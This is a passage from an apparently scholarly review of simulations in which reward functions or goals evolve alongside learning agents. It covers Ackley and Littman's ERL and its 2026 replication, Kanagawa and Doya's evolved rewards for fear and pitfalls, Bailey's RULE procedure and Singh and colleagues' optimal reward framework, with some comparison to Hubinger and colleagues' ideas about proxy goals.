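| Evolved without learning | 674 | 242 |
| Their mutated copies | 351 | 192 |
| Evolved with learning | 490 | 646 |
| Their mutated copies | 315 | 406 |

If Harvey's explanation were right, learning would help mutated copies of any good forager. Learning harmed the copies of creatures that had evolved without it, so relearning probably did not happen here. Creatures that evolved with learning do show a dynamic correlation, since they foraged much better with learning on, but Carse and Oreland doubted that this accounted for the higher average. The parents chosen in each generation ate equally well with and without learning, and a difference appeared only in their mutated offspring.

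Their own explanation, which they called tentative, depends on how the program turns the network's outputs into moves. It rounds each output to 0 or 1, so a creature whose output is 0.51 may turn the opposite way after a tiny change in its weights. Learning changes the weights throughout life, which exposes creatures this close to the threshold. Selection removes them, and the remaining creatures suffer less from mutation. Creatures that evolved with learning had outputs that stayed further from the threshold, and mutation reduced their food by about 37%, compared with 48% for the others. Repeating the experiment with graded movements would test whether the benefit was largely a product of the program's design.

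*Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, a later student experiment by Nayak and Fox, replaced the grid with a round arena where simulated robots collected pucks. It compared a population that learned to predict its sensor readings with one that did not. Over 50 generations, the two populations did not differ significantly in the average number of pucks collected. The learners were slightly ahead for the first 40 generations and behind for the last ten. The best robots without learning collected about 10.1 pucks, against 8.9 for the best learners. Nayak and Fox suggested that learning helped only until good fixed strategies had evolved, after which constant changes to the weights interfered.

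The experiment is weak evidence against the original result. It had one run per condition with only 20 robots in each generation, and successive generations of one population are not independent samples. The students also changed the robot, its senses and its network, so they could not tell whether the continuous world caused the different result. One finding agreed with Carse and Oreland's. The best robot from each population did much worse when the students switched learning off for a robot that had evolved with it, or on for one that had evolved without it.

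### Reading a goal from its parts

In Nolfi and Parisi's self-teaching robots, the evolved teaching signal was useful only in combination with the starting weights that had evolved alongside it. Nolfi and Parisi tested this directly by replacing one inherited part while keeping the other, which Ackley and Littman did not do with their five populations. An observer who looked only at the signal would have predicted worse behaviour than the robots showed. This is a reason not to treat the evaluation weights in ERL, taken alone, as the agent's goal.

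In the long-running robots, selection tested each combination of signal and starting weights only over the length of a life, and a signal that was good for 10 trials could be dangerous over 1,000. The ERL agents could also learn bad behaviour late in life, but a damaged goal was one possible cause. The robots could learn it even with exactly the signal that selection had favoured.

The prediction experiments show that the learning signal need not refer to fitness. Selection can produce starting weights that make a creature a better forager as it learns something else. An observer who saw it find more food each day would naturally but wrongly conclude that it was learning from an inner reward for eating. Its behavioural objective, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, would be food, although no part of the network represents food as something to pursue. Improvement at a task during life is therefore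 poor evidence that the learner's internal signal measures performance on that task.

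## Do the findings hold in repeat runs and larger worlds?

Nobody can repeat the ERL experiment exactly, because the published account omits many settings and a formal description of the networks' inputs. For their 2026 version, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo filled the gaps with their own choices, published the code and ran each kind of population 4,000 times.

### Four thousand short runs

Some of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's choices largely determine how hard it is to stay alive. A plant refills an agent's energy store completely, and a corpse refills half of it. An agent can reproduce once its store is 60% full, and reproducing uses half a store, so eating one plant gives an agent enough energy for a child. Carnivores can see agents from six cells away, while agents can see only four cells. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also had to decide how often plants, trees and carnivores appear, and they set both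 the learning rate and the mutation rate to 0.05. The original world may have been easier or harder to survive in than theirs.

A trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. All populations faced the same starting worlds. Besides the five kinds from the original experiment, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested agents with short lists of rules in place of neural networks.

| Population | Mean survival, neural agents | Still alive at 2,000 steps | Mean survival, rule-based agents | Still alive at 2,000 steps |
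|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% | 1,277 | 23% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 9% | 1,149 | 14% |
| Fixed networks | 905 | 3% | – | – |
| Random walk (no network or rules) | 864 | 3% | – | – |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2% | 1,013 | 6% |

The neural agents reproduce the main ranking from 1991, including the narrow gap between the top two populations. ERL populations outlasted learning-only populations by an average of 61 steps, or 6%. The reported standard errors imply a true difference of about 40 to 81 steps, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

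But the difference is small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was nearly 500 steps. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take roughly 1,000 runs of each kind. If the gap in 1991 was similar in proportion, learning alone could easily have come first by chance in an average over a few dozen runs.

The effects of evolution and learning also depended on each other. Learning lengthened survival by about 110 steps in populations with fixed networks and by about 240 steps in evolving populations. Evolution lengthened survival by 61 steps when agents could learn but shortened it by 69 steps when they could not. Evolving populations that could not learn died out 27 steps sooner than even random walkers, a small difference but too large to attribute to chance.

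Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain this last result. Inheritance itself may be the problem. Children that copy a parent's habits may all die of the same mistake, whereas in a population of unrelated random networks a few agents are likely to avoid it. The inability to learn from mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents with fixed networks also repeat their mistakes, and they outlived the random walkers. Comparing the causes of death within families would be one way to check whether inheritance is responsible.

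### Why 2,000 steps is too short to see goals decay

The survival figures don't test Ackley and Littman's most interesting claim, that inherited goals can deteriorate behind good inherited behaviour (shielding). Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo capped their runs because of limited hardware and left shielding and the Baldwin effect to future work. They say both effects were originally reported in runs of more than 3,000,000 steps. That is over 1,500 times their own cap, and longer than the one-million-step limit in the abstract of Ackley's talk.

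If births typically come 100 to 300 steps apart, 2,000 steps allow perhaps 7 to 20 generations. Mutation could alter many evaluation weights in that time, but shielding also requires selection to produce useful goals first, and then inherited behaviour good enough to make those goals less necessary. Only then can the goals decay without being selected against. These runs seem never to have produced such behaviour, since agents in the evolution-alone populations, which rely only on inherited behaviour, still did worse than random walkers after up to 2,000 steps of selection.

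A longer test may be feasible. Ten ERL runs of 3,000,000 steps would total 30 million steps, about as many as the 32 million simulated in the 4,000 trials of each of the eight populations, although each step would take longer if the populations grew large. Most attempts would fail early, since 88% of the ERL populations died out before the cap, but an experimenter could start from the 479 that survived.

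### Rules instead of networks

The rule-based agents choose moves with two rules. The first rule's condition is a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability. If the condition holds, the agent uses that rule's preferences among the four directions. Otherwise, it tries the second rule. Learning can adjust all the weights gradually, as in a network. A similar inherited list scores how good the situation is.

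The rule-based agents outlived the neural agents in every comparison. With both evolution and learning, they lasted 202 steps longer on average. Even rule-based agents that only learned outlasted neural agents with both evolution and learning, by 74 steps. In this world, then, a better brain design extended survival more than adding evolution to a worse one did.

The poor results of evolution alone also depended on the agents' design. Rule-based agents that evolved without learning survived about 150 steps longer than random walkers, roughly matching neural agents that only learned. The finding that evolution alone does worse than random walking therefore applies to these small networks over a short period, not to evolution in general.

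Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo attribute the advantage to the structure of the rules, but the rule-based agents also had a different way of scoring situations and a different learning rule. After a bad move, a rule-based agent just becomes less likely to repeat it, while a neural agent follows the riskier complementary rule. Giving the neural agents the rule-based agents' learning rule would show how much of the advantage came from that difference.

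### Which rewards evolve every time

Survival times do not show what goals evolved, and the 2026 study does not report the evolved evaluation weights. Kanagawa and Doya's food world gives more direct evidence because they recorded every agent's rewards for food (F) and movement (M). They ran their basic world five times from different random starting points, each time for about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with around 130 to 150 agents alive at a time.

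Both rewards started near 0 and could range from −10 to 10. F became positive in almost every agent in all five runs and usually exceeded 4. M was strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for movement helps newborns by giving them some reward for exploring before they have found any food, but hinders agents that already know how to forage.

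They then changed the size of the world and the placing of the food:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Reward for food (F) | Reward for movement (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6,310 | Positive, usually large | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | Positive | Either sign, somewhat lower |
| Food moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |
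| Food gathered in the centre | 74,318 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |

The liking for food is robust wherever food is hard to get. The frequency of the split in M is much less certain. Two out of five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and moving the food made the strongly positive group disappear.

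Where food was plentiful, agents lived more than ten times as long even without a strong liking for food, so selection had little effect on that liking. An easy world can therefore protect a poor goal from selection, much as good inherited behaviour does in ERL.

Selection also only weakly constrained the rewards for poor and poisonous food. The reward for poor food, which still provided some energy, ranged from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a negative reward may help an agent concentrate on better food. In most runs, agents evolved a positive reward for eating poisonous food, but they survived because their reward for normal food was higher.

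The liking for food stayed stable in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, whereas ERL's evaluation genes for food became more variable in later generations. Ackley and Littman's explanation would predict stable rewards in Kanagawa and Doya's world, because agents there inherit no behaviour and a child with a broken liking for food has no habit to fall back on. A sharper test would be to let some of the populations also inherit their parents' starting weights and see whether F then began to vary.

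### Fear of predators, and a liking for pitfalls

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) extended the food world to two species, prey that eat the food and predators that eat the prey. Each agent inherits four reward weights, one each for eating, moving, seeing prey nearby and seeing a predator nearby. A negative weight on seeing a predator amounts to fear.

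In the basic version, fear of predators dominated among the evolved prey in only three of five runs. In the other two, most prey found the sight of a predator rewarding and also strongly liked being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups may have made individual fear less necessary.

In one of the runs in which fear came to dominate, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One mostly liked the sight of predators and stayed in larger groups, while the other kept apart and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage became the larger one only between 8 and 9 million steps. An observer who stopped the run at 7 million steps would have classed it with the runs in which fear did not dominate. The evolved objective therefore depended on when it was measured as well as on the random starting point.

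Changing the conditions shifted the results in ways that were hard to predict, though they make sense in hindsight. When predators had wider mouths and so caught prey more easily, the prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. With more food, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, even though there were more predators and fewer prey. With less food, more prey preferred to be alone, presumably because prey that stay together compete for food.

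The clearest mismatch came from a world with fixed pitfalls instead of predators. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it touched a pitfall and gained only 1 from each item of food. Yet the reward for seeing a pitfall became positive in all five reported runs. Many agents died close to the pitfalls, and food tended to accumulate there, probably because agents often died before eating it. An agent drawn to pitfalls therefore found more to eat.

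The evolved reward for pitfalls resembles Hubinger and colleagues' example of a maze in which all the doors are red. Selection attached a reward to pitfalls because they were a sign of food. That reward improved fitness only while food and pitfalls occurred together. Kanagawa and Doya did not report testing evolved agents in a world where food was spread evenly, which would show how much the reward harmed them once that link was broken.

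### The runs that died out

Many populations in these simulations die out before their goals can be measured. Before the 2024 experiments, Kanagawa and Doya varied how much energy agents needed to stay alive and to move, and ran each setting ten times for about one million steps. No population died out at the settings the researchers eventually chose. Raising the basic energy needed to stay alive by half killed 30% of the populations, and doubling it killed 90%. Doubling the energy needed to move instead killed all of them.

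In the predator study, Kanagawa and Doya left out runs that ended in extinction, which left only 5 of the 13 runs with the richest food supply. This is reasonable for comparing rewards after 9 million steps, but the surviving runs may not be typical. For example, predators with wide mouths evolved a negative reward for eating, on average. A weaker appetite may have kept them from wiping out their prey. In the one wide-mouth run they left out, the predators had a strong liking for food just before the prey crashed and the predators died out.

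Some goals are missing from the surviving populations because selection removed them from every population, and others because the populations that had them died out. A researcher who counted only the surviving populations would therefore underestimate how often evolution produces a goal that is good for the individual but disastrous for the population.

Simulations without a reward function have the same difficulty. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let thousands of agents evolve on a grid of 200 by 400 cells, where resources regrow faster near other resources. They had to tune the settings to get a stable world, and even then three of their five runs collapsed after several generations. Their main analysis follows a single run.

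In that run, Hamon and colleagues found some agents that seemed to hold back from eating while food was plentiful. To check this, they placed each of 50 evolved agents alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was more plentiful, which lets the food spread. The same method would suit ERL, since it lets experimenters test a guess about what an agent is pursuing under conditions they control.

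### When a reward becomes harmful

In all the worlds described so far, the rules stay the same during a run, but an inherited goal may also fail because the world changes. Richard Bailey tested this in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, with simulated animals that eat plants, reproduce in pairs and collect coins. Coins are useless, but Bailey gave the animals a reward of 0.3 for each one, compared with 1 for having a child.

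The habit was harmless at first, when there were few coins, but Bailey steadily increased the supply. Once there were enough coins, the animals spent so much time collecting them that they starved and had too few offspring. In preliminary runs without learning, populations always survived when up to 30 coins appeared every 10 seconds, and always collapsed at 50 or more.

Bailey's remedy is a procedure called RULE (reward updating through learning and expectation). Each animal inherits from its mother a reward value for each kind of event and an expectation of how much reward of that kind it will collect by a given age. When a female gives birth, the program compares the reward she has collected with the expectation she inherited. If she has collected more reward from coins than expected, her offspring inherit a slightly higher reward value for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected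 less, both go down.

In ordinary evolution, as in ERL and in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, mutation changes a child's goals at random, regardless of what happened to its parent. Under RULE, the mother's experience determines the direction of the change, which is a form of inheriting acquired characteristics. Animals can pass these on through upbringing but generally not through genes.

Selection still matters. A mother who collects many coins passes on a higher value for coins, and that inheritance alone would make the problem worse. The value falls across the population because these mothers have fewer offspring than mothers who collect few coins.

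| What could change | Populations surviving, slower increase in coins | Populations surviving, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Inherited bodies | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0% | 0% |
| Inherited bodies and behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and rewards (RULE) | 80% | 83% |
| Behaviour, rewards and inherited bodies | 75% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 10 or 12 runs. Learning delayed the collapse but could not prevent it, because the animals kept learning to pursue the same reward. In the populations that survived with RULE, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The animals still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

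When coins provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to its maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous and their number increased slowly, the reward fell almost to zero and 75% of populations survived. With a stronger poison and a faster increase, every population died out before its rewards had changed enough.

The table does not show whether evolution can correct a harmful reward, because Bailey did not test that. In this program, evolution changes features such as body size, lifespan and energy reserves, but the reward values change only through RULE. A test would need a population whose reward values mutate at random, as they do in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds. That population might abandon coins too, though probably more slowly, and the failures with fast-acting poison show that a population's survival can depend on how quickly it changes.

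### Larger worlds

Kanagawa and Doya simulated a few hundred agents at most. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000, on grids from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Their agents have no explicit reward and do not learn during life. Each has a neural network, typically with about 22,000 weights, and passes on a mutated copy to its offspring. The agents have no evaluation network to inspect, so the study provides evidence about how reliably behaviour evolves, but only indirect evidence about goals.

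One of the worlds is a beach. Agents need water, energy and biomass, a material they must collect to reproduce. Early in a run, agents wander inland, fail to find their way back and die of thirst, leaving their biomass on the land. The water gradually runs out of biomass and the population shrinks. It can recover if some agents evolve the ability to walk inland, eat and return, a behavior Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They judged that mining had evolved when the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

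Agents that could sense compass directions evolved mining in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes (256 by 256 and up), in three of four runs at 128 by 128, and in two of four at 64 by 64. Without the compass, mining evolved in only one of the 20 runs across all sizes.

Bejjani and colleagues then made many more runs in worlds of two sizes. At any given time, populations in the 128-by-128 world were about 25 times as likely to die out as those in the 512-by-512 world. Mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger world.

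Part of the reason may be that a large world contains more agents, and so more chances for a useful mutation. Bejjani and colleagues argue that a large world isn't just the average of many small ones, because 64 small worlds with the same total area as four large ones had a lower rate of success per run. This result rules out averaging, but it is still possible that a useful mutation only has to arise by chance in one patch, and its descendants then spread through the rest of the world. Because the larger world has 16 times the area, this could explain a sixfold increase in speed.

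The effect of world size also depended on the agents' design. Every population with the smallest network died out in the 256-by-256 world, but populations with that network consistently evolved mining in the 512-by-512 world. Mining evolved in at least three out of four runs over a roughly thirteenfold range of mutation rates, and populations died out at the lowest and highest rates tested. The starting number of agents made little difference because populations soon grew or shrank to the size the world could support.

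In the 2026 version, the ERL grid is 100 by 100 cells, between the two sizes at which mining was unreliable. The sizes are not directly comparable, because a cell, a meal and a network mean different things in the two programs. Still, the mining results are a reason for caution about negative results in ERL, since a population that fails to evolve a behaviour or dies out early on a small grid might have succeeded with more room.

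The beach runs also suggest that the failure of evolution alone may partly reflect short runs. Bejjani and colleagues' agents rely entirely on inherited behaviour, like the ERL populations that did worse than random walkers. In the beach world, the earliest mining began after about 10,000 steps and most of it after 30,000 or more, so runs capped at 2,000 steps would have missed it.

Population size also affects shielding. By a standard rule of thumb in population genetics, selection can preserve a gene only if losing it reduces an individual's offspring by a fraction larger than about 1 divided by the population size. That threshold is about 2% for 50 agents and about 0.01% for 10,000. Suppose that good inherited behaviour has made a liking for food nearly redundant, so that losing it reduces offspring by 0.5%. The liking would drift almost freely among 50 agents, but among 10,000 selection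 would still preserve it in most of them. Some of the decay that Ackley and Littman attributed to shielding could therefore result from small populations. Running ERL for millions of steps on grids of different sizes would show how much.

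## How did the optimal reward framework reinterpret the simulations?

None of the five populations that Ackley and Littman compared learned from fitness itself, so their results could not show whether an evolved goal was better than a plain reward for reproducing. Nearly two decades later, Singh and colleagues built a theory around that comparison by asking which reward function would make a given learner fittest. Their 2009 and 2010 papers describe experiments in three worlds, and in each one the best reward they found differed from fitness.

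### The definition

An optimal reward is the reward function that, given to a particular learning agent, yields the highest expected fitness. In symbols:

r* = argmax<sub>r ∈ R</sub> 𝔼[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), W⟩ and W ∼ P

A program can estimate the expected fitness, 𝔼[F(h)], by simulation. It draws a world W from a distribution of worlds P and puts a newborn agent A into it. The agent learns from the reward function r for its whole life, and everything it senses and does makes up the history h. The fitness function F turns this history into a number, such as a count of meals. (In Kanagawa and Doya's world, the symbol F stood for the inherited food reward.) The program then averages this number over many worlds and lives.

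R is the set of reward functions that the agent can use, and argmax picks the one with the highest average. A covers the agent's senses, memory, learning rule and everything else about it except its reward. Two agents in the same world can therefore have different optimal rewards.

R must also contain the fitness-based reward, which equals the amount the agent adds to its fitness. If fitness is the number of children, the agent receives 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, because R includes it. The definition does not determine whether another reward does better, or by how much, so Singh and colleagues ran experiments.

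Under the optimal reward framework, the outer and inner loops should pick up different things. A reward function has to work in every world the agent might be born into, so it should reflect what those worlds have in common, such as the fact that food is nourishing. Learning can pick up facts specific to one world, such as which corner the food is in.

### Thirst, boxes and a hidden worm

The 2009 experiments used a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. In the hungry-thirsty world, food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations change only between lives. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking does not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

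The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The difference of 0.04 is a penalty for thirst, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty. When the penalty was too large, relief from thirst was so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

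In the boxes world, food sits inside two closed boxes. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and it contains food again once it closes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in this world. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time.

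The best reward in this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes led to food. They also tended to wait beside one box, whereas the first group ran back and forth between the two and ate from both.

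The widest gap appeared in a third world, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010. It is a grid of 3 by 3 cells forming three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent cannot see the worm until it reaches it, and when it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model treats the agent's current observation as the complete state of the world, so it keeps no record of which corridors the agent has just checked.

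The reward function had two terms, one for eating and one for doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place:

reward = b<sub>1</sub> × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + b<sub>2</sub> × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Agents given the fitness-based reward, with b<sub>1</sub> = 1 and b<sub>2</sub> = 0, ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5, and agents given the best values found, b<sub>1</sub> = 0.147 and b<sub>2</sub> = 0.989, ate 408.7.

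The fitness-based agents did worse than chance because their model kept predicting food where they had found it before, so they got stuck. The reward for novelty kept agents moving and made their search systematic. They still needed some reward for eating, because otherwise they would have eaten only by accident.

These experiments show that agents can end up fitter when their reward differs from fitness, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose reward terms that they thought would help, and they set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. How well fitness works as a reward also depends on the values assigned to eating and going hungry. In the grid worlds, rewarding only meals did poorly, while adding a small negative reward for every hungry step did much better, because it made untried actions look more promising than familiar ones.

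Other searches of the same worlds give some idea of how much the results depend on such choices. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, and found rewards for the hungry-thirsty world that beat the best of the original 3,240. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, used a different learner and a gradient method. In their tests of the hungry-thirsty world, a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 at all other times slightly outscored the reward their search had found, so a well-chosen fitness-based reward can be a strong competitor.

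### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attributed the gap to the agent's limits. They replaced evolution with a designer who has an objective, such as getting the agent to eat as many worms as possible, and who can give the agent any reward. Designers usually use their objective as the agent's reward. Sorg and colleagues argued that this is often a mistake when the agent has limited foresight, memory or learning ability, and that the best reward depends on which limit it has.

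One experiment tested foresight in the worm world, this time letting the agent see the worm. From the worst position, an agent had to look eight moves ahead to foresee eating it. Agents that did not plan moved randomly whatever their reward. Agents that looked eight or nine moves ahead did as well as possible with the designer's objective as their reward. For agents in between, a reward for novelty helped, in some cases at least as much as looking two more moves ahead.

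Other agents could plan any number of steps ahead but had an inaccurate model of the world. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over 200 lives of 200,000 steps each.

| Fault in the agent's picture | Random moves | Designer's objective as reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm or recall where it has looked | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
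| Cannot tell two cells in a dark room apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Does not know that the wind from a fan depends on where the worm is | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the reference agent keeps track of the corridors it has checked. In the other two rows, the reference agent is the best agent that avoids the troublesome cells. The best rewards in those two worlds penalised agents for being in cells where their model made errors, so the agents took a longer route around them. Agents with the designer's objective kept walking into the dark room and out again on the same side, or kept pushing against the wind. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the two best rewards between the worlds, both still worked well, so a reward that suits an agent's particular weakness can be useful in more than one world.

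Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward separate from the designer's goal. If "without limits" means that the designer can choose any behaviour, this is close to true by definition, since the designer can pick the best one directly. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, concluded something similar about human desires. They argued that a person who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only descendants, but that anyone else gains an evolutionary advantage by also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

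An invented example shows the mechanism. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, with food in the last one. It starts in the first cell and returns there after each meal. If it moves into the wall behind the first cell, it stays where it is. It foresees the results of its next two moves and chooses the move that leads to the most reward within them, counting later reward slightly less and breaking ties at random. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats in 1,000 moves.

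If only meals bring reward (1 each), the agent can't foresee any reward from the first two cells, so it wanders. It takes six moves on average to reach the third cell, from which it can foresee the food, and two more to eat. At eight moves per meal, it eats about 125 times. If the agent can also smell food and gets an extra reward of 0.1 for every move towards it, it walks straight there in four moves and eats 250 times. An agent that could foresee four moves ahead would eat 250 times with either reward.

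Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) wrote in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that searching for a better reward should be especially useful when agents face a range of different worlds, when the world changes, or when lives are short. In each case, an agent has too little time to learn everything for itself.

### Where ERL fits the definition

ERL has a counterpart for every part of the definition, but some of the matches are loose.

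| Part of the definition | Counterpart in ERL |
|---|---|
| Agent, A | The action network, with its starting weights and learning rule |
| Possible rewards, R | Every possible setting of the evaluation weights |
| Distribution of worlds, P | One grid, shared with all the other agents |
| History, h | One agent's life |
| Fitness, F | Unwritten, but implied by survival and reproduction |
| argmax | Mutation, reproduction and death |

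ERL has no explicit fitness function F, so nobody can calculate an agent's optimal reward and compare it with what evolved. A researcher could use each agent's number of descendants as F, but that number depends on who else is alive. A strong appetite may help an agent among timid foragers but lead to starvation among greedy ones. As the population evolves, the environments a newborn faces change too, so the best reward can change even if the simulation's rules do not.

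The definition holds the agent, A, fixed while the search varies the reward, r, and Singh and colleagues' learners started each life with almost no preference among actions. In ERL, the agent changes too, because the starting weights of its action network evolve alongside the goals. A reward that is best for an agent that starts life unskilled may make no difference to one that starts life skilled. Sorg and colleagues' version of the theory lets a designer choose the reward and the rest of the agent together, but in their experiments they varied mainly the reward.

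It is also unclear whether ERL's evaluation network is a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the primary reward is what the agent is built to collect. The agent learns from experience to predict future reward, and a rise in the prediction acts as a secondary reward. For example, a chess player feels pleased at capturing a piece long before winning the game. The ERL agent is likewise reinforced by changes in the score its evaluation network gives, so in this respect the network works like a set of predictions that the agent inherits and cannot revise.

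Because the reinforcement is the change in score at each step, its total over a whole life is just the final score minus the initial one. An agent that maximised this total would act only to end its life in a high-scoring situation. ERL agents do not do this, because their learning rule responds only to whether the last move raised the score. They fit Singh and colleagues' definition only in the loose sense that a reward drives their learning, since they do not try to maximise their total reward over time.

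### Does evolution look for a maximum?

There is a biological objection to the word "optimal". In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that evolution does not search for the best solution to a fixed problem. Organisms only have to meet a minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, and many different designs can meet it. Organisms also alter their surroundings, which changes what counts as a solution. Their argument is about reinforcement learning in general, and they cite Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper as an existing account of where rewards come from. But the argument also bears on that account, because its argmax describes a search for a maximum.

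Singh and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, writing that their arguments concern rewards that give an advantage over others and do not depend on finding the very best. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, likewise replied that describing nature as optimising describes the process and does not imply that the results are optimal. These replies answer the complaint that evolution rarely reaches a maximum, but they do not help where there is no fixed maximum to approach, as in ERL's changing population.

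In the 2026 version of ERL, the energy threshold for reproduction is a minimal criterion. This is less of a problem for the framework than it first appears, because selection still favours better foragers among the agents that reach the threshold. An agent that reaches it five times leaves more copies of its genes than one that reaches it once. The criterion matters most for traits that no longer affect how often an agent reaches the threshold, because those traits are free to drift.

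### Useful differences and neglected ones

The optimal reward differs from fitness because agents that learn from it end up fitter than agents rewarded for fitness directly. According to Ackley and Littman's account of shielding, the evolved goals late in an ERL run differ from anything useful because selection has stopped maintaining them. Merely comparing an agent's reward with fitness would reveal a mismatch in both cases.

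The corridor example can produce both kinds of mismatch. The table shows the number of meals in 1,000 moves for three agents that differ only in the reward they receive for each move towards the food. The last column shows the results for the same agents in a corridor of nine cells.

| Reward for each move towards the food | Five cells, foresees two moves | Five cells, foresees four moves | Nine cells, foresees four moves |
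|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| 0 | 125 | 250 | 42 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Among agents that look two moves ahead, selection would strongly favour the liking for moving towards food. Among agents that look four moves ahead, all three rewards do equally well in the short corridor. Even the agent that dislikes approaching food walks to it, because it foresees that the reward for eating will outweigh the dislike. Over many generations, mutation could therefore turn the liking into a dislike without any loss of fitness. In ERL, good inherited behaviour would have the same effect as longer foresight has here.

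When the corridor gets longer, the agent with the useful liking still walks straight to the food, but the agent with the decayed reward now stays at the wall and starves. It cannot foresee a meal from there, and it dislikes every step that would bring it close enough to foresee one.

The definition of an optimal reward does not distinguish among the three rewards in the middle column, because rewards that tie for the highest fitness are all optimal. The theory explains why a reward that differs from fitness can be useful, but it cannot predict which of many equally good rewards a population will drift towards.

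Even the best reward found by an exhaustive search can contain parts that hardly matter. In the hungry-thirsty world, the best reward gave the agent 1.0 when it had just eaten and was thirsty, but only 0.5 when it had just eaten and was not thirsty. This apparent preference for being thirsty after a meal probably has little or no effect on the agent's behaviour. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and chance determines whether thirst returns on the next step, so the agent has no way to seek out the higher reward.

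An experimenter could tell the two kinds of mismatch apart by giving the same agents a fitness-based reward. If the difference was useful, their fitness should fall, as it did in the worm world. If it was neglected, their fitness should stay about the same. This test would not work well in ERL, where births are too rare to learn from, but an experimenter could instead restore the evaluation weights of an earlier generation. Across repeated runs, useful differences should recur in the same direction, as the liking for pitfalls did in all five of Kanagawa and Doya's reported runs, while differences caused by drift should vary from run to run.

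Improving the outer loop, for example with a larger population, reduces neglect but makes useful differences more likely, because selection finds them more reliably. Even a perfect outer loop would give a limited learner an objective different from the outer loop's own. Removing the learner's limits would remove the reason for that difference. But Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results do not show how an agent behaves if its abilities grow while its reward stays the same.

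### How the new work cited the old

The 2009 and 2010 papers acknowledged Ackley and Littman only briefly. In 2009, Singh and colleagues described the ERL study as close to their aims, adding that it "directly evolves secondary reward functions and lacks a theoretical framework". Both points are accurate, because ERL's reinforcement has the form of a secondary reward and Ackley and Littman offered no general definition of a good one.

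In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues listed ERL among five studies that had evolved reward functions with interesting results but "did not directly address the motivational issues on which we focus". By motivational issues, they meant the difference between doing something for its own sake and doing it for what it brings. Dabney and Barto listed ERL among evolutionary methods for improving an agent's reward, and classed these methods as uninformed search. Sorg, Singh and Lewis did not cite ERL.

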